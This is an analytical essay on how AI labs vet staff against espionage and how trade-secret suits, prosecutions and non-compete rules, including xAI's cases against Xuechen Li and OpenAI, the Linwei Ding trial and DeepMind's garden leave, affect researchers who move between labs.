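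Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, said that just half of the world's top 300 AI researchers are American. She called foreign staff a "national strategic asset" and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them. After Alfozan's arrest, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should concentrate on hiring Americans. This would presumably reduce some risks, but China is also recruiting researchers, including some with no ties there. Researchers whom American labs turn away may end up strengthening the rivals that the policy was meant to hold back.

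### What the China Initiative did

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The department later prosecuted academics under the initiative for failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant forms, often without alleging that they had stolen anything. MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged by late 2021, of whom 130, or 88%, were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of those charged had been convicted by then. The department ended the programme in February 2022. The official in charge said he had seen no biased decisions, but that grouping the cases under that name had fed a harmful perception of bias.

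*Caught in the crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. These percentages could be too high for the whole group, because an advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, ran the survey and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, though percentages half as high would still be serious.

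The researchers also tracked actual moves, using the addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers. They found 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States and moved abroad between 2010 and 2021. According to a Stanford University summary of the work, departures rose 75% after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The data don't show how much of the increase was due to the prosecutions, because departures were already rising before 2018, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted 2020 and 2021.

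These findings apply only partly to labs. The academics feared prison and the loss of public grants, whereas an engineer who fails a lab's check usually risks losing a project or a job. People who join a lab also expect secrecy, while many professors did not think of their work as secret. But an engineer on a work visa who loses a job may soon have to leave the country, and some are good enough for a Chinese lab to hire them immediately. There are already signs of similar worries. After Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI employees discussed whether the government might press the company harder not to hire foreign nationals, one employee told the Washington Post anonymously. I know of no survey showing how common this fear is among lab staff.

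### Vetting by role and behaviour

Just Security proposes matching each check to the damage a person could do. For most staff, employers would only check immigration status and search government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The strictest checks, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, would apply to the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. US rules on military technology already include a version of the foreign-contacts review. They permit some companies to share data with foreign employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties, or continuing contact with government agents.

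Judging all staff against the same list of risk factors is fairer than a nationality rule and probably more secure, since it also covers citizens. But it isn't fully neutral, because the list includes continuing contact with a foreign country's nationals. A researcher from Shanghai who visits her parents every year will look riskier than a colleague from Ohio with gambling debts, unless the reviewer gives the debts proper weight. A lab can't ignore family ties either, because a foreign government would use them to threaten her. It could ask more narrowly about officials who have approached her, secret payments and undeclared jobs. It could also promise that employees who report being threatened will keep their jobs, since those under the most pressure would otherwise have the most reason to hide it.

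Grading by role also has a weakness. Alfozan held a mid-level job and had no authority to attend meetings in the executive conference room, so a role-based system might have given him a fairly light check. A review of his contacts might have raised questions, since he had said on a podcast that he helped to advise Saudi organisations, but many honest immigrants do similar things. The company identified him from camera footage after somebody found the recorder.

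Defenders of strict vetting may reply, correctly, that any check strong enough to stop a state will burden some innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of a lab's 5,000 employees work for foreign governments, and that a check catches eight of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 100 innocent people, who will make up more than 90% of those flagged. If the lab checks only the 200 people who can reach raw weights, it will wrongly flag about four.

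Suppose the lab instead bars foreign nationals, who make up 2,000 of the staff and seven of the ten spies. It will exclude 1,993 innocent people and keep three spies. The reply justifies some burden on innocent people, but not the much larger burden of a nationality rule. The reply would be stronger if nearly all spies were foreign nationals and no individual check could find them, but the public evidence doesn't establish either.

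The harm also depends on what happens to people after a check flags them. An employee who moves to another project for a month during an investigation loses much less than one who is dismissed. Human judgement also matters. The Pentagon is turning to AI to vet the China ties of professors it funds, and experts warn that software that misreads research partnerships may miss real espionage unless people make the final decision (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*).

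Deciding what a flagged employee may see is harder. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must by law disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 may make this easier by offering labs help with vetting. But employees can't correct a mistake they aren't allowed to see, and a manager could use a secret recommendation as an excuse to move a critic off a project. If the file has to stay secret, somebody independent of both the lab and the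 investigators should at least be able to read it and hear the employee's side.

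## When can a lab sue over what a departing researcher takes or knows?

A lab that believes a former employee left with its secrets can sue. In the United States it will usually rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law that lets the owner of a trade secret sue people and companies that misappropriate it. State law and the employee's contract often provide further grounds. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li, for example, combined a claim under the Act with claims for breach of his confidentiality agreement, unlawful access to computer data, and fraud.

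### What the lab has to prove

The lab must first show that it has a trade secret. The Act protects information that is valuable because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out. Model weights and unpublished training methods easily qualify, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. Much else that a lab treats as confidential may not qualify. For example, a technique that another group has published is no longer secret, even if the lab discovered it independently and never told anyone.

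The lab also has to identify the secret. A growing number of courts want enough detail for the defendant to respond, so "our training methods" is too vague. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out a $40 million verdict in a case outside AI. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove others could have discovered the claimed secrets lawfully.

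Next, the lab must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Finally, it must prove that the particular defendant misappropriated the secret, either by acquiring it through improper means or by disclosing or using it without consent. A company that receives a secret from someone else is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the information was a trade secret and that the person had obtained it improperly or was breaking a duty by sharing it. A lab can therefore have a good case against an engineer who copied its code but none against the company that hired the engineer.

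### Why the law rewards heavy controls

The Act does not list the measures that count as reasonable, so plaintiffs tend to cite every control they have. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes the measures xAI cited when it sued OpenAI. xAI said it had restricted its Grok model's code to a small group, limited data transfers to outside systems, and monitored unusual downloads. It also attached its confidentiality agreements and noted that departing employees had to certify that they had returned or deleted everything.

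The requirement that a lab take steps to protect its secrets makes sense, because a company that leaves its plans unsecured has little reason to complain when somebody reads them. But a lab with too few controls may lose the right to sue, while a court is unlikely to hold extra controls against it. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend almost any restriction that would help show in court that the lab protected its secrets. The test doesn't account for the burden on researchers, or for dangers that go unnoticed because two teams were not allowed to compare results.

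This effect is probably modest. Reasonable measures fall well short of what would stop a foreign government, and labs need most of these controls against hackers anyway.

The kinds of information labs claim as secret may matter more for safety. xAI's list of alleged secrets included "proprietary safety tuning protocols", alongside source code and methods for cooling datacentres. If a court accepted that such protocols were trade secrets, a researcher who brought a rival a secret method for making models refuse dangerous requests could face the same kind of claim as one who took the code. The Act gives immunity for some confidential reports to officials and lawyers, but not for using secrets to help a new employer.

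### Files, memory and skill

Suppose a researcher spends two years improving how a lab trains its models, then joins a rival. If she copied the training scripts to her own laptop, the lab has the kind of evidence courts handle most easily. Forensic experts can often establish when she copied the scripts, and she can return or delete them.

She has also run hundreds of experiments and can tell sooner than most people when a training run is going wrong. The lab paid for that experience but does not own it. Courts let employees take the general skill and knowledge of their trade to their next job, because otherwise changing employers would mean starting a new career.

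Trade secrets are harder to protect when a departing researcher carries them in her memory. She may remember the exact mix of data that made the lab's last model so good. Courts generally treat such a detail as a trade secret whether it is in a file or in someone's head, so using it at a rival lab could be misappropriation. But she can't return or delete a memory, and her old employer can rarely see whether she is using it. Some courts have responded by barring people from jobs where they would inevitably use what they remember, but California rejects this approach.

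Knowledge of failures is an even harder case. Courts have sometimes protected information about what does not work, but a researcher who remembers that three months of work on a promising method failed can hardly avoid steering her new team away from it.

Companies draw the line between an employee's skill and a trade secret where it suits them. In its suit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that a former finance executive regarded xAI's datacentre operations as its "secret sauce". OpenAI pointed out in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the executive had been describing the datacentre team. The difference matters because a company can own a deployment plan but not its staff.

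### xAI's case against Li

OpenAI offered Li a job on 28 July 2025, and he accepted by 1 August. xAI alleges that he uploaded Grok's entire source code to a personal cloud account before leaving. It also alleges that he signed a certificate about returning company material and violated it almost immediately.

xAI sued on 28 August and asked for an emergency order to keep him out of OpenAI, as Daily Journal's *xAI seeks emergency order blocking ex-engineer from joining OpenAI* (2025) reported. On 2 September Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a temporary restraining order. Li had to hand over his devices and accounts and identify everywhere he might have stored xAI's information. He could take no role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of it. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and he never worked there.

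Li was also under criminal investigation. According to his court filings, FBI agents searched him and his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and took three phones, several computers, notebooks, bank receipts and a flash drive. Prosecutors could use his answer against him if he told xAI where he had stored its files, so he invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. On 9 September Lin ruled that he had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions. In a civil case, however, the court may hold a defendant's silence against him.

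The restraining order reflected Lin's early view that xAI was likely to succeed against Li, not a finding that he had stolen anything. Lin scheduled a hearing for 2 December 2025 on a longer-lasting injunction. Her later rulings in OpenAI's favour did not decide xAI's case against Li.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had run a coordinated campaign to obtain xAI's secrets through eight departing employees. The allegations varied widely from one employee to another. The table shows how OpenAI described the original complaint in its motion, which is one side's account.

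| Former employee | What xAI alleged | What was missing, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Uploaded source code to a personal account while talking to an OpenAI recruiter | Any transfer of the code to OpenAI, where he never worked |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code to a personal device and kept it for at least a few weeks | Any sign that he still had the code when he started at OpenAI |
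| A senior finance executive | Refused to sign an exit certificate and took a similar job on datacentres | Any document or file that the executive took |
| Five others | Left to work at OpenAI | Any wrongdoing |

The most suspicious detail was a message that OpenAI's recruiter sent Li over the encrypted app Signal about a link, which xAI believed led to cloud storage. The next day, xAI alleged, Li uploaded its code to a cloud account. But the account was his own, and OpenAI said the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits. xAI also believed that Li had revealed confidential information in a presentation at a job interview, but OpenAI said the presentation never happened.

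Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026, before either side had needed to produce evidence, and gave xAI three weeks to try again. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. Facts consistent with wrongdoing are not enough if an innocent explanation fits them equally well. *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) nevertheless reported the ruling as a failure of evidence.

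xAI argued first that OpenAI had induced its employees to steal. It relied on the timing of the departures, the shared recruiter, the Signal messages, and the fact that the downloads happened during job negotiations. A company that was simply hiring good engineers would have produced much the same record. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets or made anyone's job depend on delivering them. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote, in a passage quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

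xAI's other argument was that an employer is responsible for what its employees do at work. This failed for Li because he had never been an OpenAI employee. Beck Reed Riden point out that xAI's early success had contributed to the problem. By keeping Li out of OpenAI, the restraining order also removed any basis for claiming that he had used the code there. Fraiture did join, but the complaint gave no facts to show that he used xAI's secrets after he started. Lin added that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026), but OpenAI was the only defendant in this case.

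xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The company filed a new complaint in March, which relied heavily on how OpenAI had recruited Li.

On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* gives the main reason as being that asking someone to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal trade secrets. Lin regarded questions about previous projects as a "routine" part of hiring. If asking them counted as inducement, a company could be liable for files a candidate had secretly copied. xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed something confidential. Lin thought another attempt would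 be "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI has appealed. In its opening brief of 24 August it argued that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and given bad actors a roadmap for avoiding liability, as MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reported. It also complained that she had improperly discounted supporting allegations from former employees.

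Other plaintiffs have met this high standard. In July 2025 Lin allowed a similar claim by the logistics company Flexport to proceed. Flexport alleged that a former employee kept its secrets after joining a competitor, which then quickly launched a product with similar functions. In 2019 another judge in the same court granted an early injunction to WeRide, a self-driving car company. A rival founded by WeRide's former chief executive was demonstrating advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another executive left WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide.

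Labs rarely get clues like these. They release models with new abilities all the time, so a sudden improvement at a rival proves little. Even a model's developers usually can't trace an ability to a particular piece of code or training technique. The evidence is in the rival's internal systems, which a plaintiff can search only after showing that its claim is plausible. xAI is right that a lab could use stolen training code without leaving any sign visible to outsiders, but its complaint contained little reason to think OpenAI had done so.

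The appeal may affect more than these two companies. Apple has also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI worked with former Apple employees to take confidential information and speed up its hardware business, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*.

### Waymo and Uber

Waymo v. Uber, the best-known earlier case of this kind, involved much more evidence about the new employer. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left in January 2016 and founded Otto, which Uber bought that year. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before he left.

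Before completing the purchase, Uber commissioned a forensic investigation of what Levandowski and some of his colleagues still held, and Waymo eventually obtained the report. A judge barred Levandowski from Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensors in dispute. Uber dismissed him when he would not cooperate with its own inquiry. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so no jury decided whether Uber had used the secrets. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information.

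Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and received an 18-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he went to prison.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The government can also prosecute trade secret theft. It must prove that a person knowingly took a trade secret, intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. It does not need to show that a new employer benefited. Economic espionage is a separate offence, which requires that the person knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

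Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, who joined Google as an engineer in 2019, of taking thousands of pages about its AI chips and supercomputers, including 105 documents that they said were trade secrets. He founded a company in China in 2023, and prosecutors pointed to documents about plans to replicate and improve Google's computing platform there. They first charged him with four counts of theft, and later with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

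His lawyers argued that he did only what many Silicon Valley engineers do before starting a company. They described the copies as personal notes to help him retain what he had learned, according to The Wire China. They also told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported.

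In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones. Miller (2026) quotes him in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* as calling it a "rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on a required element, here that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is good evidence that lab secrets can be stolen, but much weaker evidence that a foreign state was behind the theft.

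Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding's lawyers said Google had suffered no actual loss and asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000. Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

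Ding and OpenAI both stressed in their defence that nobody had shown any use of the secrets. This worked for OpenAI, which was not proven to have taken part in the copying, but Ding was still convicted on the theft charges. A researcher who copies company documents to remember two years of work is therefore taking a serious risk, even if the documents never leave a private folder.

### What suits deter, even when they fail

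OpenAI called xAI's suit an attempt to intimidate employees who might leave, and later accused xAI of trying to "bully" those who had left. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, since it was the defendant and the company doing the hiring. But a suit can hurt individuals long before a court rules.

Li lost his new job within weeks. He also had to defend himself against his former employer while under criminal investigation, and each case made the other harder to fight. A lab can treat a long lawsuit as an ordinary business expense, but an engineer usually can't. A lawsuit can also harm people who aren't defendants. xAI named the five former employees in the last row of the table in a public complaint alleging a scheme to steal secrets, although it alleged nothing against them beyond taking a new job. OpenAI asked the court to strike those passages.

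Searches of personal devices may worry researchers most. A lab has good reason to request them, because it can't recover its files without knowing where they are. But a phone that may contain source code will also contain family messages, job applications and perhaps conversations with a journalist or regulator. An employee who kept copies of safety memos as evidence would have to explain them to the lab's lawyers.

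The Act offers some protection against abusive suits by letting a judge order a plaintiff that brought a claim in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees. OpenAI invoked this rule. Such awards are rare. Most courts require proof both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive, and the Ninth Circuit has reversed an award where the motive was missing. A researcher who defeats a weak but sincere claim will therefore probably have to pay their own lawyers, unless a contract or a new employer covers the bill.

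It is hard to tell how many people stay in their jobs because of the risk of being sued. People who stay leave no court record, and an engineer who turns down an offer may have several reasons.

### The labs' reply

Labs answer that without these suits they would have no remedy for real theft. Criminal prosecution is a poor substitute, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring and must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. Ding's restitution was tiny compared with what Google spends on its chips. Only a fast civil order can force someone to reveal where the copies are before they spread. If courts refused such orders, labs would presumably share less with their own researchers and become more suspicious of anyone who seemed likely to leave.

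This is a good argument for suing people when logs or forensic evidence indicate that they copied files. It also gives some support to xAI's complaint about employers, since an engineer could never repay the value of a frontier model's source code, and a rival that secretly used it would keep the benefit. But it does not justify accusing people who merely resigned, or treating a run of departures as evidence of theft.

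The main question in xAI's appeal is how much a lab must know before it can search a rival's systems. A lower bar would help labs whose secrets were stolen, but it would also let a rich company demand a competitor's code and internal messages after losing a few engineers to it, and frighten other engineers who are thinking of leaving. Lin's stricter approach seems the better default, because a lab that cannot yet show what its rival did can still sue the person who copied the files, while researchers who copied nothing have little hope of recovering what a suit costs them.

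## Can a lab stop a researcher from joining a rival?

A lab can rarely prove that a departed researcher is using what she remembers, so many employers try to delay or prevent her move to a rival. California forbids most of their methods, but Britain allows many of them, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used them to keep departing researchers out of rival labs for up to a year.

### How employers delay or prevent a move

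The most direct method is a non-compete clause, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Employers in Britain and most US states don't have to pay the former employee during that time. Payment is required in France, Germany and Italy, according to the UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

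A researcher on garden leave has resigned but is still an employee. During her notice period, the company keeps her at home on full pay and forbids her to work for anyone else. A contract can provide for garden leave followed by a non-compete period. It can also forbid her to recruit former colleagues, which stops a team leader from taking the whole team along.

Equity makes leaving expensive without forbidding it. Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, so a researcher with $2 million of shares due to vest next year gives up that sum by leaving now. A rich rival can compensate her, so equity mostly holds back people whom no rival will compensate, or who want to leave the industry. Some employers also cancel shares, but only if the person joins a competitor.

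An employer may be able to block a move even without a noncompete clause. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can bar someone from a job because she could not do it without using her old employer's secrets. The law firm Proskauer describes the doctrine as an alternative to proving misappropriation. In the best-known case, from 1995, a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that for several months kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's plans for the coming year, and the court doubted that he could set them aside. It also distrusted him because he had not been candid about the move.

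### California's ban

California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as for people who sell a company. In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008), the state's supreme court struck down a clause that barred a tax manager from serving some of his accountancy firm's clients for 18 months, even though he could still work for anyone else. The legislature has since written that ruling into the statute, which now voids non-compete clauses in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600*).

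A void non-compete clause can still deter an employee from leaving if they believe it is valid. California's legislature found that employers kept asking staff to sign such clauses and that the prospect of litigation discouraged people from moving, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm. Since 2024, the state has therefore made it unlawful even to include a non-compete clause in an employment contract (section 16600.1, quoted in Vaquill AI's guide to the law). Since then, an employer that signs or tries to enforce a void clause has also committed a civil violation, and employees who sue successfully can recover their legal fees (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*).

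Section 16600.5 also applies regardless of where the employee signed the contract, even if she worked outside California. The practical reach of this rule is unclear. A year after the section took effect, no California appeals court had interpreted it, and Fisher Phillips, another employment law firm, described conflicting readings.

The ban covers more than non-compete clauses. California courts have long applied section 16600 to agreements not to recruit colleagues, as Jackson Lewis' *California Enacts Legislation to Support State’s Prohibitions on Employee Restrictive Covenants* explains. The section also covers contracts that the employee never signed, such as a deal between two companies not to hire each other's staff. In 2015, Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle a suit by employees over alleged deals of this kind.

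Employers have more freedom with equity. A lab can let a researcher's unvested shares lapse when she leaves, whatever she does next, but it generally can't take away what she has already earned if she joins a competitor. In 1965 California's supreme court struck down a term that ended a retired employee's pension for working for a competitor. Since January 2026, section 16608 has also restricted "stay-or-pay" terms, which make employees repay money if they leave, though a company can still reclaim some signing bonuses.

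California law doesn't clearly rule out garden leave either, in which a departing employee stays on the payroll but stops working. A promise not to compete with one's current employer is valid in California, according to Justia's summary of a 2020 appeal, *Techno Lite, Inc. v. Emcod, LLC*. But most Californian employees can resign without notice, so a lab can offer a departing researcher three months' paid leave but would probably struggle to impose it on someone who wants to start elsewhere next week.

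California's courts also reject inevitable disclosure. Douglas Whyte, the top sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, took a similar job at its rival Kwikset. He had managed Schlage's account with Home Depot, which made up 38% of Schlage's sales. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement but no non-compete clause. In 2002 the Court of Appeal refused to block the move. According to LexPlug's *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company*, an employer needs evidence of actual or threatened misappropriation. The court reasoned that the doctrine of inevitable disclosure would impose a non-compete clause on someone who had never agreed to one.

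This can leave a company without a remedy even when it has good grounds for suspicion. In Hooked Media v. Apple (2020), a start-up showed that its former employees were doing similar work at Apple. One had written a detailed plan for a similar recommendation system within weeks of arriving, and an expert found the two companies' source code alike. According to JD Supra, the court thought the plan and the code suggested only that the engineers had drawn on knowledge and skills gained at Hooked. A lab whose former researchers rebuilt its training method from memory might well lose for the same reason.

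### Other states and the failed national ban

Most other states enforce a non-compete clause if its duration and geographical area are reasonable, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). North Dakota and Oklahoma have bans like California's. In 2025, Washington State, where Microsoft is based, banned the clauses only for employees earning less than about $123,000, far below what leading AI researchers earn. That year Florida began letting employers hold highly paid staff to restrictions of up to four years. Illinois and some other states had also adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, according to Quimbee, a legal reference service.

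The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act is closer to California's position. It does not let a judge stop someone from taking a job. The judge can attach conditions to the job, but only based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. For example, the order that temporarily kept Xuechen Li from working at OpenAI rested on xAI's evidence that he had copied its code. But a lab can add a claim under state law, and in a state that accepts inevitable disclosure, that claim may succeed where the federal one cannot.

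A national ban would have removed many of these differences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, adopted a rule in 2024 against most non-compete clauses. A Texas court struck it down nationwide that August, a few weeks before it was due to take effect. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the courts found the FTC had exceeded its legal authority and the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means the agency had not properly justified it.

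In September 2025, under new leadership, the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals over the non-compete rule and turned to individual employers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025). It formally deleted the rule on 12 February 2026 through its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). The agency still objects to some non-compete clauses and called them an enforcement priority at its January workshop, *Moving Forward* (2026). A lab with unusually harsh terms might therefore face an investigation, but for most researchers, whether a lab can stop them from joining a rival still depends on their state.

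### Google DeepMind's restrictions in Britain

Google DeepMind is based in London, and in Britain a non-compete clause is unenforceable unless the employer can show it is reasonable. Courts accept clauses longer than 12 months only in exceptional cases. But an employee who challenges a clause and loses generally has to pay the employer's legal costs as well as her own. The Department for Business and Trade estimates that about five million employees in Great Britain have non-compete clauses, which typically last about six months.

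Former DeepMind employees described the company's terms to Business Insider in 2025. According to TechSpot's summary of their account, people working on projects such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, often faced six-month restrictions, and senior researchers could face a year. Some spent this time on garden leave at full pay.

The complaints had become public that March, when Nando de Freitas, a Microsoft AI vice president and former DeepMind director, posted a message to DeepMind's staff. He wrote that desperate employees contacted him every week to ask how to get around their notice periods and non-compete clauses, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. He advised people not to sign such contracts. His employer, a competitor, would benefit if DeepMind's researchers could leave more easily, but the former employees' accounts support his description of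 the terms.

Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". Six months is typical in Britain, but it is harder to judge whether Google is selective, because its reply included no figures and two of the former employees called six-month clauses common. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that staff are separately disputing a lifelong ban on criticising the company, which Google plans to ease for new hires.

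These restrictions delay many moves but evidently don't prevent them. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki published in Fortune (2026). The figures don't show how long these people had to wait, or how many others stayed because of the wait.

### Why a year is so long in AI

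One former DeepMind employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would hire someone that far in advance. A lab that recruits a researcher to work on its next model may have finished that model by the time the researcher can start a year later.

Her knowledge also goes out of date while she is on leave. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, then after a year the same result will need only about 35% as much (2^(−12/8)). A lawyer on leave can keep up by reading new judgments, but reading papers isn't enough for an AI researcher, because labs keep much of their best work secret and she can't practise on their unreleased models or run experiments on thousands of chips.

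Noncompetes may cause more hardship for other workers than for AI researchers. A hairdresser who can't work at a nearby salon for six months, and gets no pay, may be unable to cover the rent. A DeepMind researcher on garden leave still gets a good salary and may enjoy the time off. But she loses a larger share of her value to employers, and if she resigned over safety, she also loses a year she could have spent working on it at another lab.

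### Would a short paid delay protect the secrets?

If secrets go stale as quickly as skills do, a lab should not need to keep anyone away for long. Suppose that the benefit a rival gets from a secret each month shrinks steadily, halving every *h* months. If the researcher starts *d* months late, the delay prevents this share of the rival's total benefit:

1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*)

| Time for the secret's value to halve | Prevented by a 3-month delay | By 6 months | By 12 months |
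|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 8 months | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 24 months | 8% | 16% | 29% |

A short delay works well for secrets that quickly lose their value, such as launch plans or the latest experimental results. In the first row, a six-month delay prevents three-quarters of the rival's benefit. Another six months adds only 19 percentage points, while the researcher loses at least as much again. For a durable technique, even a full year leaves the rival with most of the benefit, and a British court would be unlikely to enforce a delay long enough to change that.

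DeepMind's publication rules give some idea of how long its secrets stay valuable. Fortune cites a 2025 report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. If six months is enough for those papers, a twelve-month wait seems hard to justify for a researcher who knows the same material. But DeepMind chooses what to publish, and presumably keeps its most durable secrets out of papers. The eight-month figure in the second row is also only a rough guide, because it measures progress across the whole field rather than how long any particular secret stays valuable.

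On this evidence, a delay of three to six months seems defensible for researchers who know a lab's current plans. A year seems defensible only for the few who know something that rivals are unlikely to discover soon. No delay helps much against someone who has copied files, since she can pass them on while she waits.

An unpaid restriction on joining a rival costs the lab almost nothing, so the lab has little reason to exempt people who know nothing sensitive. Under garden leave, the lab keeps paying the researcher's salary, so it has to decide whether keeping each person away from a rival is worth the money. That expense is a weak restraint on a company as rich as Google, but the researcher at least has an income.

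### Where British reform stands

In May 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced a three-month limit on non-compete clauses but did not act on it. In November 2025 its Labour successor asked for views on four options: a time limit, an outright ban, a ban below a salary threshold, or a ban below the threshold with a three-month limit above it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA 2026) supported combining a salary threshold with a time limit. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) noted that the government seems to have abandoned an earlier idea of making employers pay people during a non-compete period.

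A ban that applied only below a salary threshold would probably exclude most AI researchers, while the combined option would cut a one-year non-compete clause to three months.

On 29 September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter from 22 technology founders and executives against non-compete clauses, long notice periods and garden leave. The signatories, who run companies that want to hire from larger ones, called labour mobility a "collective action problem" because no company wants to drop its restrictions while competitors keep theirs (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*).

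Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate so that non-compete clauses would "no longer be a barrier to hiring" for promising start-ups. He gave no scope or timetable, according to *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026). Financial and consulting groups asked him to reform the clauses rather than abolish them, arguing that businesses need them to protect confidential information. The autumn Budget clarified little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

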